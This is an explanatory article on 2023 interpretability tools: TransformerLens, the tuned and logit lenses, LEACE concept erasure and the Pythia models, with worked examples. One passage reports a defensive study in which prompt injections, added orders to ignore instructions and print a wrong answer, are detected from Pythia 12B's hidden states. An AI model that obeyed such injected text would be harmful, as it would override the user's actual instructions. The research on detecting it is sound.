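# Interpretability tools of 2023: TransformerLens, the tuned lens, LEACE, Pythia and Tracr

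## Looking inside a transformer with TransformerLens

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out what algorithm a trained neural network runs by studying its weights and activations. Weights are the numbers learned during training, which stay fixed afterwards. Activations are the numbers and vectors the network computes while processing an input. Anyone who has downloaded a language model can print all of these numbers, but there are millions of them and they are unlabeled, so researchers need software to read, compare and change them.

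Five open tools from around 2023 made that work possible outside the large laboratories. Neel Nanda wrote TransformerLens, a library for reading and editing a model's activations, in 2022, and other researchers took it up the next year. In January 2023, David Lindner and colleagues at DeepMind published Tracr, which compiles a short human-written program into the weights of a transformer that runs it. In March, Nora Belrose and colleagues published the tuned lens, which turns a model's intermediate activations into a guess at the next word. In June they published LEACE, a method for deleting a chosen piece of information from a model's activations. Stella Biderman and colleagues at EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, released Pythia in April, a family of language models with a public record of their training.

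### The parts of a transformer

All five tools concern the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. Researchers usually study GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019.

A transformer takes in text as tokens, which are word pieces from a fixed vocabulary. GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,257 tokens. GPT-2 small turns each token into a vector of 768 numbers and adds another vector for its position in the text. The result is the initial value of the residual stream, a running vector at each token position that all twelve layers read from and add to. Because each layer only adds to the stream, the final vector is the sum of the initial vector and every layer's contribution. The value of the stream at one layer and one position is called a hidden state.

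Each layer has twelve attention heads followed by an MLP (multilayer perceptron). The heads move information between token positions. Each head computes a query vector at the receiving position, and a key vector and a value vector at that position and every earlier one. The matches between the query and the keys determine how much weight each position gets, with the weights adding up to 1. The head uses these weights to average the values, multiplies the result by an output matrix, and adds it to the stream. Information therefore travels only from earlier tokens to later ones. The MLP then processes each position separately.

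Before either part reads the stream, layer normalisation subtracts the mean of the vector's 768 numbers from each one, divides by their standard deviation, multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds a learned bias.

After the last layer and one more normalisation, a final matrix called the unembedding turns the hidden state into one score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. The probabilities therefore depend only on the differences between logits, and stay the same if 5 is added to every logit.

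A circuit is a set of these components that together carry out an identifiable task. Finding circuits was what Nanda had in mind.

### Hook points

Nanda had worked on Anthropic's interpretability team, which had a good internal tool for this. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues described it in *Garcon* (2021). Garcon ran a model on a server, across as many processors as the model needed, and gave names to "probe points" inside it. A researcher could attach a small function to any probe point. The function could save the array of numbers passing through, and could replace it before the model continued. Garcon was only about 1,000 lines of code, but it depended on Anthropic's own infrastructure and was no use to anyone else.

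After leaving Anthropic for independent research, Nanda found plenty of open-source software for running and training models but very little for examining their internals. In the TransformerLens readme, Nanda describes being "extremely frustrated by the state of open source tooling". Nanda therefore wrote a library called EasyTransformer, soon renamed TransformerLens, and credited Garcon as the model for its core features. Unlike Garcon, which was for very large models, TransformerLens was for small models in a free online notebook. Its stated aim was to keep the time between having an idea and seeing a result as short as possible.

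The library is built on two design choices. First, it loads the weights of many different open models (more than 40 in the early versions) into a single class, HookedTransformer, so attention patterns and hidden states have the same names and shapes in every model. Second, Nanda wrapped every activation in that class in a hook point, a function that returns its input unchanged. A researcher can attach a hook to this function to read or replace the activation.

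The *Transformer Lens Main Demo Notebook* illustrates hooks with a toy network that squares its input, adds 3, squares the result and subtracts 4. For an input of 5, the successive values are 25, 28, 784 and 780. If a hook replaces the output of the second square with 0, the network outputs −4.

PyTorch, the software in which most of these models are written, has hooks that attach to layers and give access to their inputs and outputs. They can't reach a quantity computed partway through a layer, such as the attention probabilities, unless the programmer made it a separate module. TransformerLens hooks attach to activations, so they can reach these intermediate values regardless of how the layer is structured. PyTorch hooks also stay in place until someone removes them, so a forgotten hook can easily spoil the next experiment unnoticed.

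Nearly all everyday work in TransformerLens uses two calls. `run_with_cache` runs the model once and stores every activation, or only selected ones, since storing all of them for a large model can exhaust the memory. `run_with_hooks` runs the model with a list of edits, applied through hooks, and removes the hooks afterwards. If a hook crashes midway, the hooks stay attached and their edits affect later runs.

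### Two experiments on GPT-2 small

Ablation means removing or overwriting part of a model's activations to see what changes. In the notebook, Nanda feeds GPT-2 small one sentence from the abstract of the GPT-2 paper and sets the value vectors of head 8 in layer 0 to zero. (The notebook's text refers to head 7, but the code that produced these numbers uses head 8.) The loss, which measures how badly the model predicts each next token, rises from 3.999 to 5.453. Undoing the logarithm in the loss shows that the typical probability of the correct token falls from about 1 in 55 to about 1 in 233.

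That is a large effect for one head out of 144, though it was measured on only one sentence. It suggests that later parts of the model depend on the head, but doesn't show what the head does. Even the dependence is uncertain, because a value of exactly zero may be one the later layers never received in training. Stefan Heimersheim, who posts as StefanHex and wrote an early tutorial for the library, rarely uses zero-ablation because it can break the model in ways that produce odd results.

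Activation patching avoids the problem by overwriting an activation with a real one from another run. Nanda's example is a test called indirect object identification. In the clean prompt, John and Mary go to a store, and the text ends with "Mary gave a bottle of milk to", so the next word should be John. The corrupted prompt changes one token to make John the giver, so the answer is Mary. The measure is the logit for John minus the logit for Mary at the last position, which is 4.276 on the clean prompt and −2.738 on the corrupted one. GPT-2 small therefore gives John about 72 times the probability of Mary on the clean prompt, and Mary about 15 times the probability of John on the corrupted one.

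The experiment then goes like this. Run the clean prompt and store its activations. Run the corrupted prompt, but at one layer and one token position replace the hidden state with the stored clean one. Record the logit difference. Do this for every combination of layer and position, about 200 runs in all, and put each result on a common scale:

score = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

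A patch that has no effect scores 0, and a patch that restores the clean behaviour scores 1. The denominator here is 4.276 + 2.738 = 7.014, so a patched difference of 0.769 scores (0.769 + 2.738) / 7.014 = 0.5. At that score, John is still about twice as likely as Mary. The two names are equally likely when the difference is zero, which scores 0.39.

The result is unusually tidy. In the early layers, only the position of the giver's name matters, the one token that differs between the prompts. The information stays there until attention heads in layers 7 and 8 (counting from 0) move it to the final position, where the model uses it to predict the answer. Patching the giver's name in later layers has almost no effect.

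This kind of patching shows where information is and when it moves. Patching individual heads instead of whole hidden states shows which head moves it. Heimersheim did this with the prompt "Her name was Alex Hart. When Alex", which should continue with "Hart". In GPT-2 small the movement was spread over several layers, so he switched to a two-layer model that can also do the task. There, head 2 in layer 0 wrote information about the first name onto the position of the surname, and head 6 in layer 1 used it to find the surname and copy it to the end. Their attention patterns were consistent with this, since the first head attended to the previous token and the second to "Hart". Researchers call this pair an induction circuit, and it continues any sequence that appeared earlier in the text. Heimersheim was fairly sure of this explanation, though he suspected that a third head supported a second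 version of the circuit and didn't test this.

Nanda's notebook has a quicker search for induction heads. It feeds the model a sequence of 50 random tokens twice and measures how much each head attends to the token 49 places back, which is the one that followed the current token's first occurrence. Head 5 in layer 5 of GPT-2 small stands out. The common implementation was meant to let the same code run on different models, so Nanda repeats the search on DistilGPT-2, a compressed version with half the layers, by changing the model's name and rerunning the code.

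### Why the weights differ from the original

Older versions of TransformerLens rewrote a model's weights by default when loading it. This makes the model's parts easier to interpret without changing its predictions, but it has confused people, so the steps are worth understanding.

Layer normalisation is awkward because it sits between the residual stream and every component that reads from it. Most of it can be moved elsewhere. Let x be the vector after centring and dividing, w and b the learned weight and bias of the normalisation, and W and B the weights and bias of the linear step that comes next. With diag(w) standing for the matrix that has w on its diagonal, the two steps together compute

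(x diag(w) + b)W + B = x(diag(w)W) + (bW + B)

So the library can store diag(w)W as the new weight matrix and bW + B as the new bias, and drop w and b. This is called "folding in" layer normalisation. The division by the standard deviation stays a separate step because it is not linear.

The other steps rely on similar redundancies. Every component subtracts the mean of the residual stream before reading it, so the mean has no effect, and the library removes it from all the weights that write to the stream. A head's attention proportions always add up to 1, so a constant bias in its value vectors adds the same constant to the output. The library moves those constants into one bias for the whole layer. It also centres the unembedding, which shifts all the logits at a position by the same amount. According to the documentation for TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.weight_processing module*,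 this changes the logits but not the log probabilities.

The output probabilities are therefore the same as the original model's, up to rounding, but the weights, biases, hidden states and raw logits differ. Differences between logits don't change, so the John and Mary numbers are unaffected. A researcher who trains a classifier on hidden states from the original model and then applies it to hidden states from TransformerLens is mixing two coordinate systems, and won't see an error message. Centring has to stay off for models that use RMS normalisation, a variant that doesn't subtract the mean, because their outputs depend on that mean.

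Folding can also make a hidden bias visible. GPT-2 has no bias on its output scores, but its final layer normalisation has one, and folding turns it into a fixed bonus or penalty for every token. The comma gets 7.03 and " the" gets 6.98, while a junk token, " RandomRedditor", gets −3.83. The model has stored roughly how common each token is. John gets 2.90 and Mary gets 1.60, which makes John about 3.7 times as likely before the prompt has any effect. That difference of 1.30 is part of the 4.276 on the clean prompt, and a careful experiment would swap the names to average it out.

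By default, TransformerLens also puts a special marker at the start of every text, because heads tend to attend to the first token when no other token is relevant, and without the marker that token is a real word. The marker matters on short prompts. In a version of the test with Claire and Mary, the logit difference is 6.754 with the marker and 2.782 without it.

### Who used it

The TransformerLens gallery lists eight pieces of research from 2023 that used the library. They include a study of "grokking", in which a small network memorises its training examples and much later learns a general method; a circuit for Python documentation strings in a four-layer model; the tuned lens paper; and work on automated circuit discovery. Nanda, who created the library, is an author of five of the eight, so the list is a limited measure of how far the library had spread, although the other three show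 that other researchers were using it within months.

Teaching probably spread TransformerLens further. Callum McDougall used it to write the interpretability exercises for ARENA, a training course for people going into AI safety research, and students there rebuild the induction and John and Mary experiments. McDougall called the library "invaluable" to the course in a comment on Manifund, a site where small projects raise money. While arguing for a donation on the same page, another supporter, Sheikh Abdur Raheem Ali, counted more than 500 public code repositories that depended on the package, including some from Meta, Redwood Research and Apollo Research.

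Download counts are even weaker evidence. The *transformer_lens* page on DepScope, a third-party tracker, lists 19,775 weekly downloads in April 2026. PyPI, the index that distributes Python packages, doesn't display download counts, for reasons given in the Python Packaging User Guide's *Analyzing PyPI package downloads*. Local caches lower the count, scripts raise it, and mirrors can do either. An automated test that reinstalls the package every night counts as much as a person starting a research project, and download counts don't measure whether the resulting research was right.

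### The price of one implementation

Researchers could write an experiment once and run it on any supported model because contributors to TransformerLens had re-created each architecture by hand inside HookedTransformer. They worked from the reference code in the software library of Hugging Face, the company that most open models come from, and converted the models' weights to fit.

New models came out faster than volunteers could add them. When the software engineer Bryce Meyer took over maintenance, missing models were among the most common complaints, and many people did not know how to add one. A worse problem, which Meyer described in *TransformerLens 2.0*, was making sure that the library's logits matched Hugging Face's. The project had automatic tests for the smaller models in each family, but the smallest Llama model had 7 billion parameters, too many to test routinely. A mismatch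 matters more here than in ordinary software, because a circuit found in a slightly wrong copy of a model may not exist in the original.

Version 3.0, released in April 2026, drops the common implementation. *TransformerLens 3.0* (Larson, 2026) describes its replacement, TransformerBridge, as an inversion of the old design. The bridge runs Hugging Face's own code and wraps it in a layer of standard names and hook points. Someone still has to write an adapter for each architecture, recording where its embedding, attention, MLP and normalisation are, but nobody has to rewrite the computation. Version 3.0 launched with support for 48 architectures and some 9,000 models, whereas version 2.0 supported about two dozen model families. A test suite compares each adapter's outputs with the original model's.

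The bridge also leaves the weights as they are, and applies folding and centring only if the user calls `enable_compatibility_mode`. A notebook from 2023 will mostly run after a change to the line that loads the model, but without that call its hidden states will not match the old ones. The TransformerLens migration guide describes this as the biggest change in behaviour. The first release of the bridge had no supported way to spread a model over several processors, although HookedTransformer already had one. HookedTransformer still works throughout the 3.x versions, but Larson intends to remove it in the next major version.

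### nnsight and nnterp

Other developers had reached the same conclusion earlier. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) describes nnsight, a library that wraps any PyTorch model without rewriting it. A researcher writes instructions for changing the activations inside a block of code. The library records these instructions as a graph and runs them only when the block ends, as part of the model's own computation. In the paper's example, setting three neurons in layer 16 of Llama 3.1 8B to 10 makes the model complete "The truth is the" with a word like "lie". This edit takes three lines with nnsight, compared with six using ordinary PyTorch hooks.

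Because the experiment is stored as a graph, separate from the model, it can run on another machine. Adding `remote=True` sends it to NDIF, a shared service that keeps large models loaded, up to Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters, and runs many people's experiments on them. NDIF was motivated by a survey of 184 interpretability papers. Of those published since February 2023, 60.6% studied models that scored below 40% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which guessing gets 25%. Better open models existed by then, and Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues attribute the use of weaker ones at least partly to engineering difficulties. TransformerLens may also have contributed by making small models very convenient to study, but the survey doesn't show whether it did.

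Unlike TransformerLens, nnsight doesn't give model parts the same names across architectures. It keeps Hugging Face's names, which put the layers at `transformer.h` in GPT-2 and at `model.layers` in Llama, so code written for one fails on the other. Dumas (2025) restored common names in *nnterp*, a thin layer on top of nnsight that renames the parts of more than 50 model variants to a single scheme without changing the computation. When it loads a model, nnterp checks that outputs have the expected shapes, that attention probabilities add up to 1 and that edits change the result.

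Those checks are useful because a wrapper can break when the library it wraps changes. In version 4.54 of Hugging Face's library, the layers of Llama and Qwen models began to return a bare array of activations instead of a tuple with the array as its first item. Code that took the first item now got the first slice of the array and kept running. According to Dumas, this caused silent bugs in many interpretability experiments, and nnterp's checks caught the change on the first day. He admits that they are sanity checks, and access to attention proportions is still fragile because it depends on variable names inside Hugging Face's code. TransformerBridge wraps the same library, so its users face a similar risk. The old HookedTransformer did not have this problem because it ran its own code.

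## The tuned lens and LEACE: reading and removing information in hidden states

Activation patching can show that a hidden state contains information the model depends on, but not what that information is. The tuned lens helps a researcher read that information, and LEACE removes a chosen part of it to show how the model performs without it.

### The logit lens

The tuned lens repairs an older method called the logit lens. In *interpreting GPT* (2020), a blogger who writes as nostalgebraist took hidden states from the middle of GPT-2 and applied the final normalisation and the unembedding to them, as if the remaining layers did not exist. For a hidden state h and an unembedding matrix U,

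LogitLens(h) = LayerNorm(h) U

This gives logits at every layer, and so a probability for every token. In GPT-2 the first layers often give nonsense, the middle layers give plausible guesses, and the later layers approach the final output. After the text "We train GPT-3, an aut", an early guess was "oreceptor", which later layers changed to the correct "oregressive".

The transformer architecture doesn't guarantee that the logit lens will work. A model could rotate its vectors between layers and still compute the same output, but the lens would then produce nonsense. nostalgebraist suggested that it works on GPT-2 because each layer only adds to the residual stream, so the coordinates tend to keep their meaning. nostalgebraist also warned that the lens shows only part of what the activations contain.

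Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) found in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* that the method failed on several newer open models, including GPT-Neo and BLOOM. On GPT-Neo-2.7B, it gave nothing interpretable before layer 21, even in a version that kept the model's last layer. On BLOOM, the top guess in more than half the layers was often just the input token.

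The logit lens is also biased. Belrose and colleagues averaged the lens's probability for each token over a large body of text, did the same for the model's final output, and measured the KL divergence between the two averages, which is zero when they are identical. At most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, the divergence was 4 to 5 bits. The divergence between the final outputs of Pythia 160M and Pythia 12B, which differ 75-fold in size, is only 0.0068 bits. Because the lens's bias is so large, a change in its output from one layer to the next may only mean that the bias is shrinking.

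### One translator per layer

One problem with the logit lens is that it assumes the remaining layers add nothing. If those layers add roughly the same vector to every hidden state, the reading is off by that vector. The coordinates of the hidden states also drift with depth. In Pythia 12B, for example, layer 4 introduces two dimensions with such large variance that they dominate the others.

The tuned lens corrects for both problems with a matrix A and a vector b, learned separately for each layer:

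TunedLens(h) = LogitLens(A h + b)

The vector b stands in for the average missing contribution, and A realigns the coordinates with those of the final layer. Belrose and colleagues call each pair (A, b) a translator. Training starts with a translator that changes nothing and adjusts it to minimise the KL divergence between the model's final output and the lens's output, without changing the model's own weights. This takes 250 steps of 262,144 tokens each, or about 66 million tokens. A full set of translators takes less than an hour to train on a machine with eight GPUs.

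The lens is trained to match the model's own output rather than the true next token. Training on the true token would reward a translator for using anything in the hidden state that helps to predict text, including patterns that the model never uses, so a good prediction might come from the translator rather than the model. When the target is the model's output, a translator is not rewarded for predicting the text better than the model does.

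The tuned lens predicted text better than the logit lens on every model family in the study, and its bias was much lower. Translators trained on LLaMA 13B also worked on Vicuna 13B, a chat model fine-tuned from it, and were at most 0.3 bits per byte worse than translators trained on Vicuna itself.

### Two tests of the tuned lens

A lens could still rely on features that the model does not use. To check, Belrose and colleagues searched for the direction in the hidden state whose removal changed the lens's output most, then repeated the search among directions at right angles to those already found. They removed a direction by replacing the hidden state's component along it with its average value. They then removed the same directions from the model's hidden states and ran the remaining layers.

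At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, the directions that had the most influence on the lens's output also tended to have the most influence on the model's, with a rank correlation of 0.89. No direction had a large influence on the lens's output but little on the model's. This is good evidence that the lens and the model depend on the same directions, but they could still use them differently. In Pythia 160M, Belrose and colleagues also replaced the values along the ten most important directions with values from other texts and compared how the two outputs shifted. The shifts agreed better at later layers, so the lens is less trustworthy at early ones.

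The other test had a practical aim, to detect prompt injections, which are pieces of text that try to override a model's instructions. Belrose and colleagues ran Pythia 12B on nine multiple-choice tasks, with and without an added order to ignore all instructions and print a particular wrong answer. They recorded the probability of each answer at every layer and gave these trajectories to standard outlier detectors trained only on normal prompts. The score was the chance that a detector ranks a random injected prompt as more unusual than a random normal one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

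The tuned lens detected injections perfectly or nearly so on five of the nine tasks, but a simpler baseline scored 1.00 on all five. The baseline measures how unusual a single middle-layer hidden state is, without translating it into tokens. It beat the tuned lens on two other tasks, by 1.00 to 0.74 on MC TACO and by 0.75 to 0.64 on SciQ. The lens won only on ARC-Challenge, by 0.81 to 0.57, and the two tied on ARC-Easy. All the attacks used the same wording. The experiment shows that injections leave a trace in the hidden states, but it gives little reason to use a lens to find it.

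### A lens fitted to the answer

The main objection to the tuned lens is that a translator learns to reproduce the final output, so it may show what the model will output and hide what the hidden state represents.

Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024), in *Do Llamas Work in English?*, chose the logit lens for this reason. They gave Llama-2 prompts such as a request to translate the French word "fleur" into Chinese. In the first half of the layers, the logit lens showed neither the Chinese word nor the English one. The probability of "flower" then rose sharply, and the Chinese word overtook it only near the end. They wrote that a tuned lens trained to turn those middle states into the final Chinese output would "optimize away" the signal they were looking for. How much it would hide depends on the text used for training, but the concern follows from the method.

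The tuned lens doesn't always hide differences between a model's intermediate predictions and its final output. Belrose and colleagues gave models prompts whose worked examples had wrong answers, and on some tasks the lens's predictions from earlier layers were more accurate than the model's final output. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) used sequences from hidden Markov models, which are random processes whose correct next-token probabilities can be calculated. Readings from intermediate layers came closer to those probabilities than the model's output did.

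Direct comparisons of the two lenses are mixed:

- In the early layers, rare tokens dominate the logit lens's top guesses and common tokens dominate the tuned lens's. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) takes the rare tokens as a sign that the logit lens can't decode those layers. But common tokens are also what a trained translator would produce if the hidden state told it nothing, so they need a separate check.
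- *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) found that the tuned lens made answers slightly harder to read on all four Llama and Mistral models it tested. It used a simpler translator that could not rotate the coordinates, so this counts only weakly against the original.
- On the image positions of models that take both images and text, *LatentLens* (2026) found that the tuned lens gained 1.8 percentage points on one model pair and did worse than the logit lens on three. The paper's own method beat both by a wide margin. Its translators had about 1.15 million image tokens to learn from, far fewer than the 66 million text tokens in the original recipe.

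In July 2026 Anthropic introduced the Jacobian lens, a replacement for the logit lens, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Like the tuned lens, it multiplies the hidden state by a matrix before unembedding it, but it computes the matrix differently. For each layer, it measures how a tiny change in the hidden state would change the final hidden states at the same position and all later ones, and averages this over 1,000 prompts.

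*A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper*, which Anthropic requested, explains why this should work better than the tuned lens. A translator learns which final states usually follow a given hidden state, so it also picks up associated ideas that later layers have yet to compute. A tiny change doesn't set off that later processing. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) cites the Anthropic work as evidence that the tuned lens skips intermediate steps even more than the logit lens does.

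The Jacobian lens also takes later positions into account, and the reviewer attributes most of its measured gain over the logit lens to this. After "Michael Jordan", for example, the word "basketball" is unlikely to come next but quite likely to come soon. The lens's readings are mostly noise in the first third of the model, and it covers only concepts that correspond to a single token. The reviewer also expects it to miss some concepts and report others falsely.

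### When a linear classifier can only guess

Even a faithful reading of a hidden state doesn't show whether the model depends on the information. Ablation can test this if it removes all of the information and changes nothing else.

*LEACE* (2023) gives an exact condition for removing a concept from hidden states so completely that no linear classifier can recover it. A linear classifier scores each class with a weighted sum of the numbers in the hidden state, plus a constant. Hidden states "linearly guard" a concept if no linear classifier can predict it with a lower average loss than the best constant guess. *LEACE* proves that this happens exactly when every class has the same mean hidden state.

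If all the classes have the same mean hidden state, a linear classifier can do no better than a constant guess under any convex loss, such as the cross-entropy loss used to train most classifiers. This is because the classifier's average loss over a class is at least as high as its loss at the class's mean, and at a shared mean it makes the same guess for every class. If the means differ, a linear classifier can lower its cross-entropy loss by putting some weight on the difference.

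Equal means are equivalent to zero covariance between the class label and every number in the hidden state. Many edits achieve this, including the useless one of setting every hidden state to zero. LEACE is the linear edit, with a constant shift allowed, that makes the smallest mean squared change:

r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − μ)

Here μ is the mean hidden state. The calculation has three steps:

1. The matrix W whitens the data, which means rescaling it so that it has the same variance in every direction and no correlations.
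2. The projection P picks out the part of the whitened data that covaries with the class label, and the edit removes this part.
3. The matrix W⁺ undoes the whitening.

Suppose a hidden state has only two numbers, x1 and x2, and belongs to one of two equally likely classes with means (1, 0) and (−1, 0). Across both classes, each number has variance 2 and their covariance is 1. The obvious edit is to set x1 to zero, since only the mean of x1 differs between the classes. This is an orthogonal projection, and its mean squared change is the average of x1², which is 2.

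That edit removes more than necessary. x2 has the same mean in both classes and is correlated with x1, so we can use it to restore part of what the edit removed. The best linear estimate of x1 from x2 is (Cov(x1, x2) / Var(x2)) · x2 = x2/2, so LEACE maps (x1, x2) to (x2/2, x2). Both classes then have mean (0, 0), and the mean squared change is 2 − 1 + 0.5 = 1.5.

In the whitened data, the difference between the classes points along (0.79, −0.21) instead of (1, 0). Removing that direction and undoing the whitening puts every point on the line x1 = x2/2. Ordinary LEACE needs labels only for fitting. If the class of each hidden state is also known when the edit runs, a variant called Oracle LEACE can subtract the class means, which reduces the change to 1.

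### Scrubbing part of speech from every layer

Deleting a concept at one layer may not be enough, because later layers can compute it again from other information. *LEACE* therefore introduces concept scrubbing, which deletes the concept at every layer. An edit at one layer changes the hidden states at all later ones, so the procedure works through the layers in order. It fits LEACE at the first layer, applies it, runs the edited states through to the next layer, and repeats.

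The experiment removed part-of-speech information, such as whether a word is a noun or a verb, from Pythia and LLaMA models. It compared LEACE with SAL (spectral attribute removal), an older method that uses an orthogonal projection like the one that sent (x1, x2) to (0, x2). A control removed a random subspace with the same number of dimensions. The table gives the loss in bits per byte, where lower is better. The last column is the loss from predicting each token from its overall frequency alone.

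| Model | No edit | Random erasure | LEACE | SAL | Frequency only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 3.24 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 13B | 0.66 | 0.66 | 1.84 | 3.26 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 3.16 | 2.90 |
| Pythia 160M | 0.90 | 0.99 | 2.79 | 3.53 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.70 | 0.72 | 2.25 | 3.44 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.64 | 0.66 | 3.57 | 4.17 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 | 4.69 | 2.66 |

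*LEACE* concludes that language models rely heavily on part-of-speech information and that its edits are more "surgical" than SAL's. The comparison with SAL holds for all seven models, but it is much less clear whether the edits are surgical in any absolute sense.

With LEACE, Pythia 12B scores 3.20, which is worse than the 2.66 from word frequency alone. A model that had lost only part-of-speech information would still have the topic and the meanings of the preceding words, so it should easily beat the frequency baseline. Even a model with no information about the context could match that baseline. The extra 0.54 bits must come from confident wrong predictions, probably because the edits produce hidden states unlike any seen in training. The rise from 0.62 to 3.20 therefore can't measure how much Pythia 12B relies on part of speech. LLaMA 30B scores 1.96, well below its frequency baseline,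 so its result is easier to believe, though some of its rise may also come from damage caused by the edits.

LEACE is "surgical" only in that it is guaranteed to make the smallest change to the hidden states at one layer, measured by squared distance. Such a change can still have a large effect on later layers. The random control is also inconclusive, because erasing fewer than twenty random directions out of several thousand removes very little of the variance in the hidden states.

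In the scrubbing experiments, pure LEACE made the hidden states at some layers of some models grow until the computation broke down. This can happen because LEACE's projection is oblique and, unlike an orthogonal projection, can lengthen a vector. The experiments therefore used a blend of LEACE's and SAL's projections wherever the LEACE edit would have increased the total variance. The blend still equalises the class means, but it no longer makes the smallest possible change.

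Pont and Garth (2026) measured this kind of side effect directly in *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* by erasing one concept with LEACE and recording how much harder it became to predict another. When they separated the unwanted concept from the task before erasing it, the lowest accuracy of any group rose by 21.89 points on average, while about as much of the unwanted concept remained readable.

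### What stays readable after erasure

The theorem covers only linear classifiers. Suppose one class always has the value 0, and the other has −1 half the time and 1 half the time. Both means are 0, so LEACE changes nothing, but a nonlinear classifier that checks whether the value is 0 is always right. If the classes are equally common, even a linear rule that assigns values above 0.5 to the second class and the rest to the first is right 75% of the time. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which covers convex losses, because accuracy isn't one. A linear classifier trained with cross-entropy would learn to make the same prediction for every input. The MLPs in a transformer are nonlinear, so the model itself may still be able to use a concept after LEACE has removed it.

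The guarantee also holds exactly only on the data used to fit the edit, and only for the population as a whole. In *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) studied chest X-rays from a hospital in New Zealand. The task was to detect a collapsed lung, and the private attribute was whether the patient had a chest tube. The two are strongly associated. A collapsed lung appears in 88% of the images that show a tube and 11% of the rest.

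He and colleagues prove that, because of this association, LEACE can't remove the tube signal within each diagnosis group if the hidden states still contain a linear signal for the diagnosis. The overall covariance between the hidden states and the tube label is the sum of a part from differences within the groups and a part from the difference between them. LEACE makes the sum zero. If the diagnosis signal remains, the part between the groups is not zero, so the part within the groups has to cancel it. In the experiment, the tube was still detectable among patients with the same diagnosis. The edit could look safe despite this, because an attacker who had only the edited data did worse at detecting tubes than someone who knew only the diagnosis.

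Their alternative, TC-LEACE, equalises the means within each diagnosis group. It recovered most of the accuracy on the diagnosis that linear classifiers had lost with LEACE, and leakage within the groups was about the same as with LEACE. But the tube remains linearly readable across the whole population, because it is associated with the diagnosis.

SPLINCE, another variant, still equalises the class means over the whole population, but also keeps the covariance between the hidden states and the task label unchanged. In the two-number example, suppose the covariance with the task label is (1, 1). LEACE would shrink it to (0.5, 1). SPLINCE keeps it at (1, 1) by sending (x1, x2) to (x2, x2), which raises the mean squared change from 1.5 to 2.

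Both outputs depend only on x2, so a linear classifier trained from scratch on either one, without a penalty on large weights, would make the same predictions. SPLINCE can therefore help when the classifier is already fixed or is trained with such a penalty. It doesn't solve the X-ray problem, though. It preserves the linear signal for the task while equalising the overall means, so He and colleagues' proof applies to it too, and the attribute stays linearly readable within at least one task group.

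## Pythia: language models with a public training record

Researchers apply the tuned lens and LEACE to a model at one point in time, usually after training. To find out when a mechanism formed or which text it came from, they also need checkpoints (copies of the weights saved during training) and a record of the text the model had been trained on by each checkpoint.

Before 2023, no public model family combined a complete public training record with consistent training across model sizes. *Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) compared six widely used families. Meta had not released the training data for OPT, and some OPT models had only two public checkpoints. GPT-Neo came closest, with public data and at least 30 checkpoints per model, but its models differed in tokenizer, data order and details of architecture, any of which could explain a difference between a small model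 and a large one. BLOOM's developers mostly used one data order, but when training became unstable they went back to an earlier point and skipped the text that had caused the problem, without documenting what they skipped.

### Linking a checkpoint to its data

Pythia models come in eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. EleutherAI trained each size twice, once on the Pile, its own collection of English text from 22 sources, and once on a copy without near-duplicates. Within each version, it used the same text in the same order for all eight models. Every model has 154 public checkpoints: the untrained network at step 0, then steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, then every thousandth step up to 143,000.

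A step is one update of the weights. At each step a model reads 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens, or 2,097,152 tokens, so the whole of training covers

2,097,152 × 143,000 = 299,892,736,000 tokens,

or about 300 billion. The checkpoint at step 65,000 comes after 65,000 × 2,097,152 ≈ 136 billion tokens, 45% of the way through. EleutherAI also published a tool that recovers the exact text of any batch. If a behaviour appears between steps 64,000 and 65,000, a researcher can look up the 1,024,000 sequences that the model read in between.

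The deduplicated Pile has only 207 billion tokens, so the models trained on it begin a second pass shortly before step 99,000. Biderman and colleagues found no sign that the second pass hurt benchmark scores and no clear benefit from deduplication.

Pythia's developers put consistency ahead of performance. The smaller models, for example, used batches four to eight times the usual size so that each training step would cover the same amount of data for every model. The one remaining inconsistency is that the 1B model used a different number format. According to the project's readme, copied on Ecosyste.ms, this was necessary because the model's loss spiked and could not recover in the format the others used.

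Pythia also keeps the embedding matrix, which turns tokens into vectors, separate from the unembedding matrix, whereas GPT-2 uses one matrix for both. Biderman and colleagues separated them because earlier work suggested that this makes interpretability research easier, citing the tuned lens paper. The two matrices hold 73% of the parameters in Pythia 70M, so the layers between them, which do most of the computing, are much smaller than the model's name suggests.

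### Three experiments on the training record

To test how the frequency of pronouns affects gender bias, Biderman and colleagues went back to a checkpoint 21 billion tokens (7% of training) before the end. They resumed training on the same text in the same order, but with feminine pronouns in place of masculine ones. They did this for four model sizes, and for the 1.4B model they also ran a version that covered the last 63 billion tokens (21%).

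The retrained models showed less bias on two benchmarks. In WinoBias, a model chooses "him" or "her" for a person described by occupation. The score is the share of answers that match the stereotype, so 0.5 is unbiased. Every retrained model scored lower than its original, and the 6.9B model went from favouring the stereotype to favouring its opposite. Bias also fell on CrowS-Pairs, which measures how often a model gives a stereotyped sentence a higher probability than a less stereotyped version. General language performance dropped only slightly.

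Some of the drop in the WinoBias score may reflect a general shift towards feminine pronouns rather than a weaker association between gender and jobs. On a test with equal numbers of male and female stereotypes, a model that always answered "her" would score 0.5 and appear unbiased.

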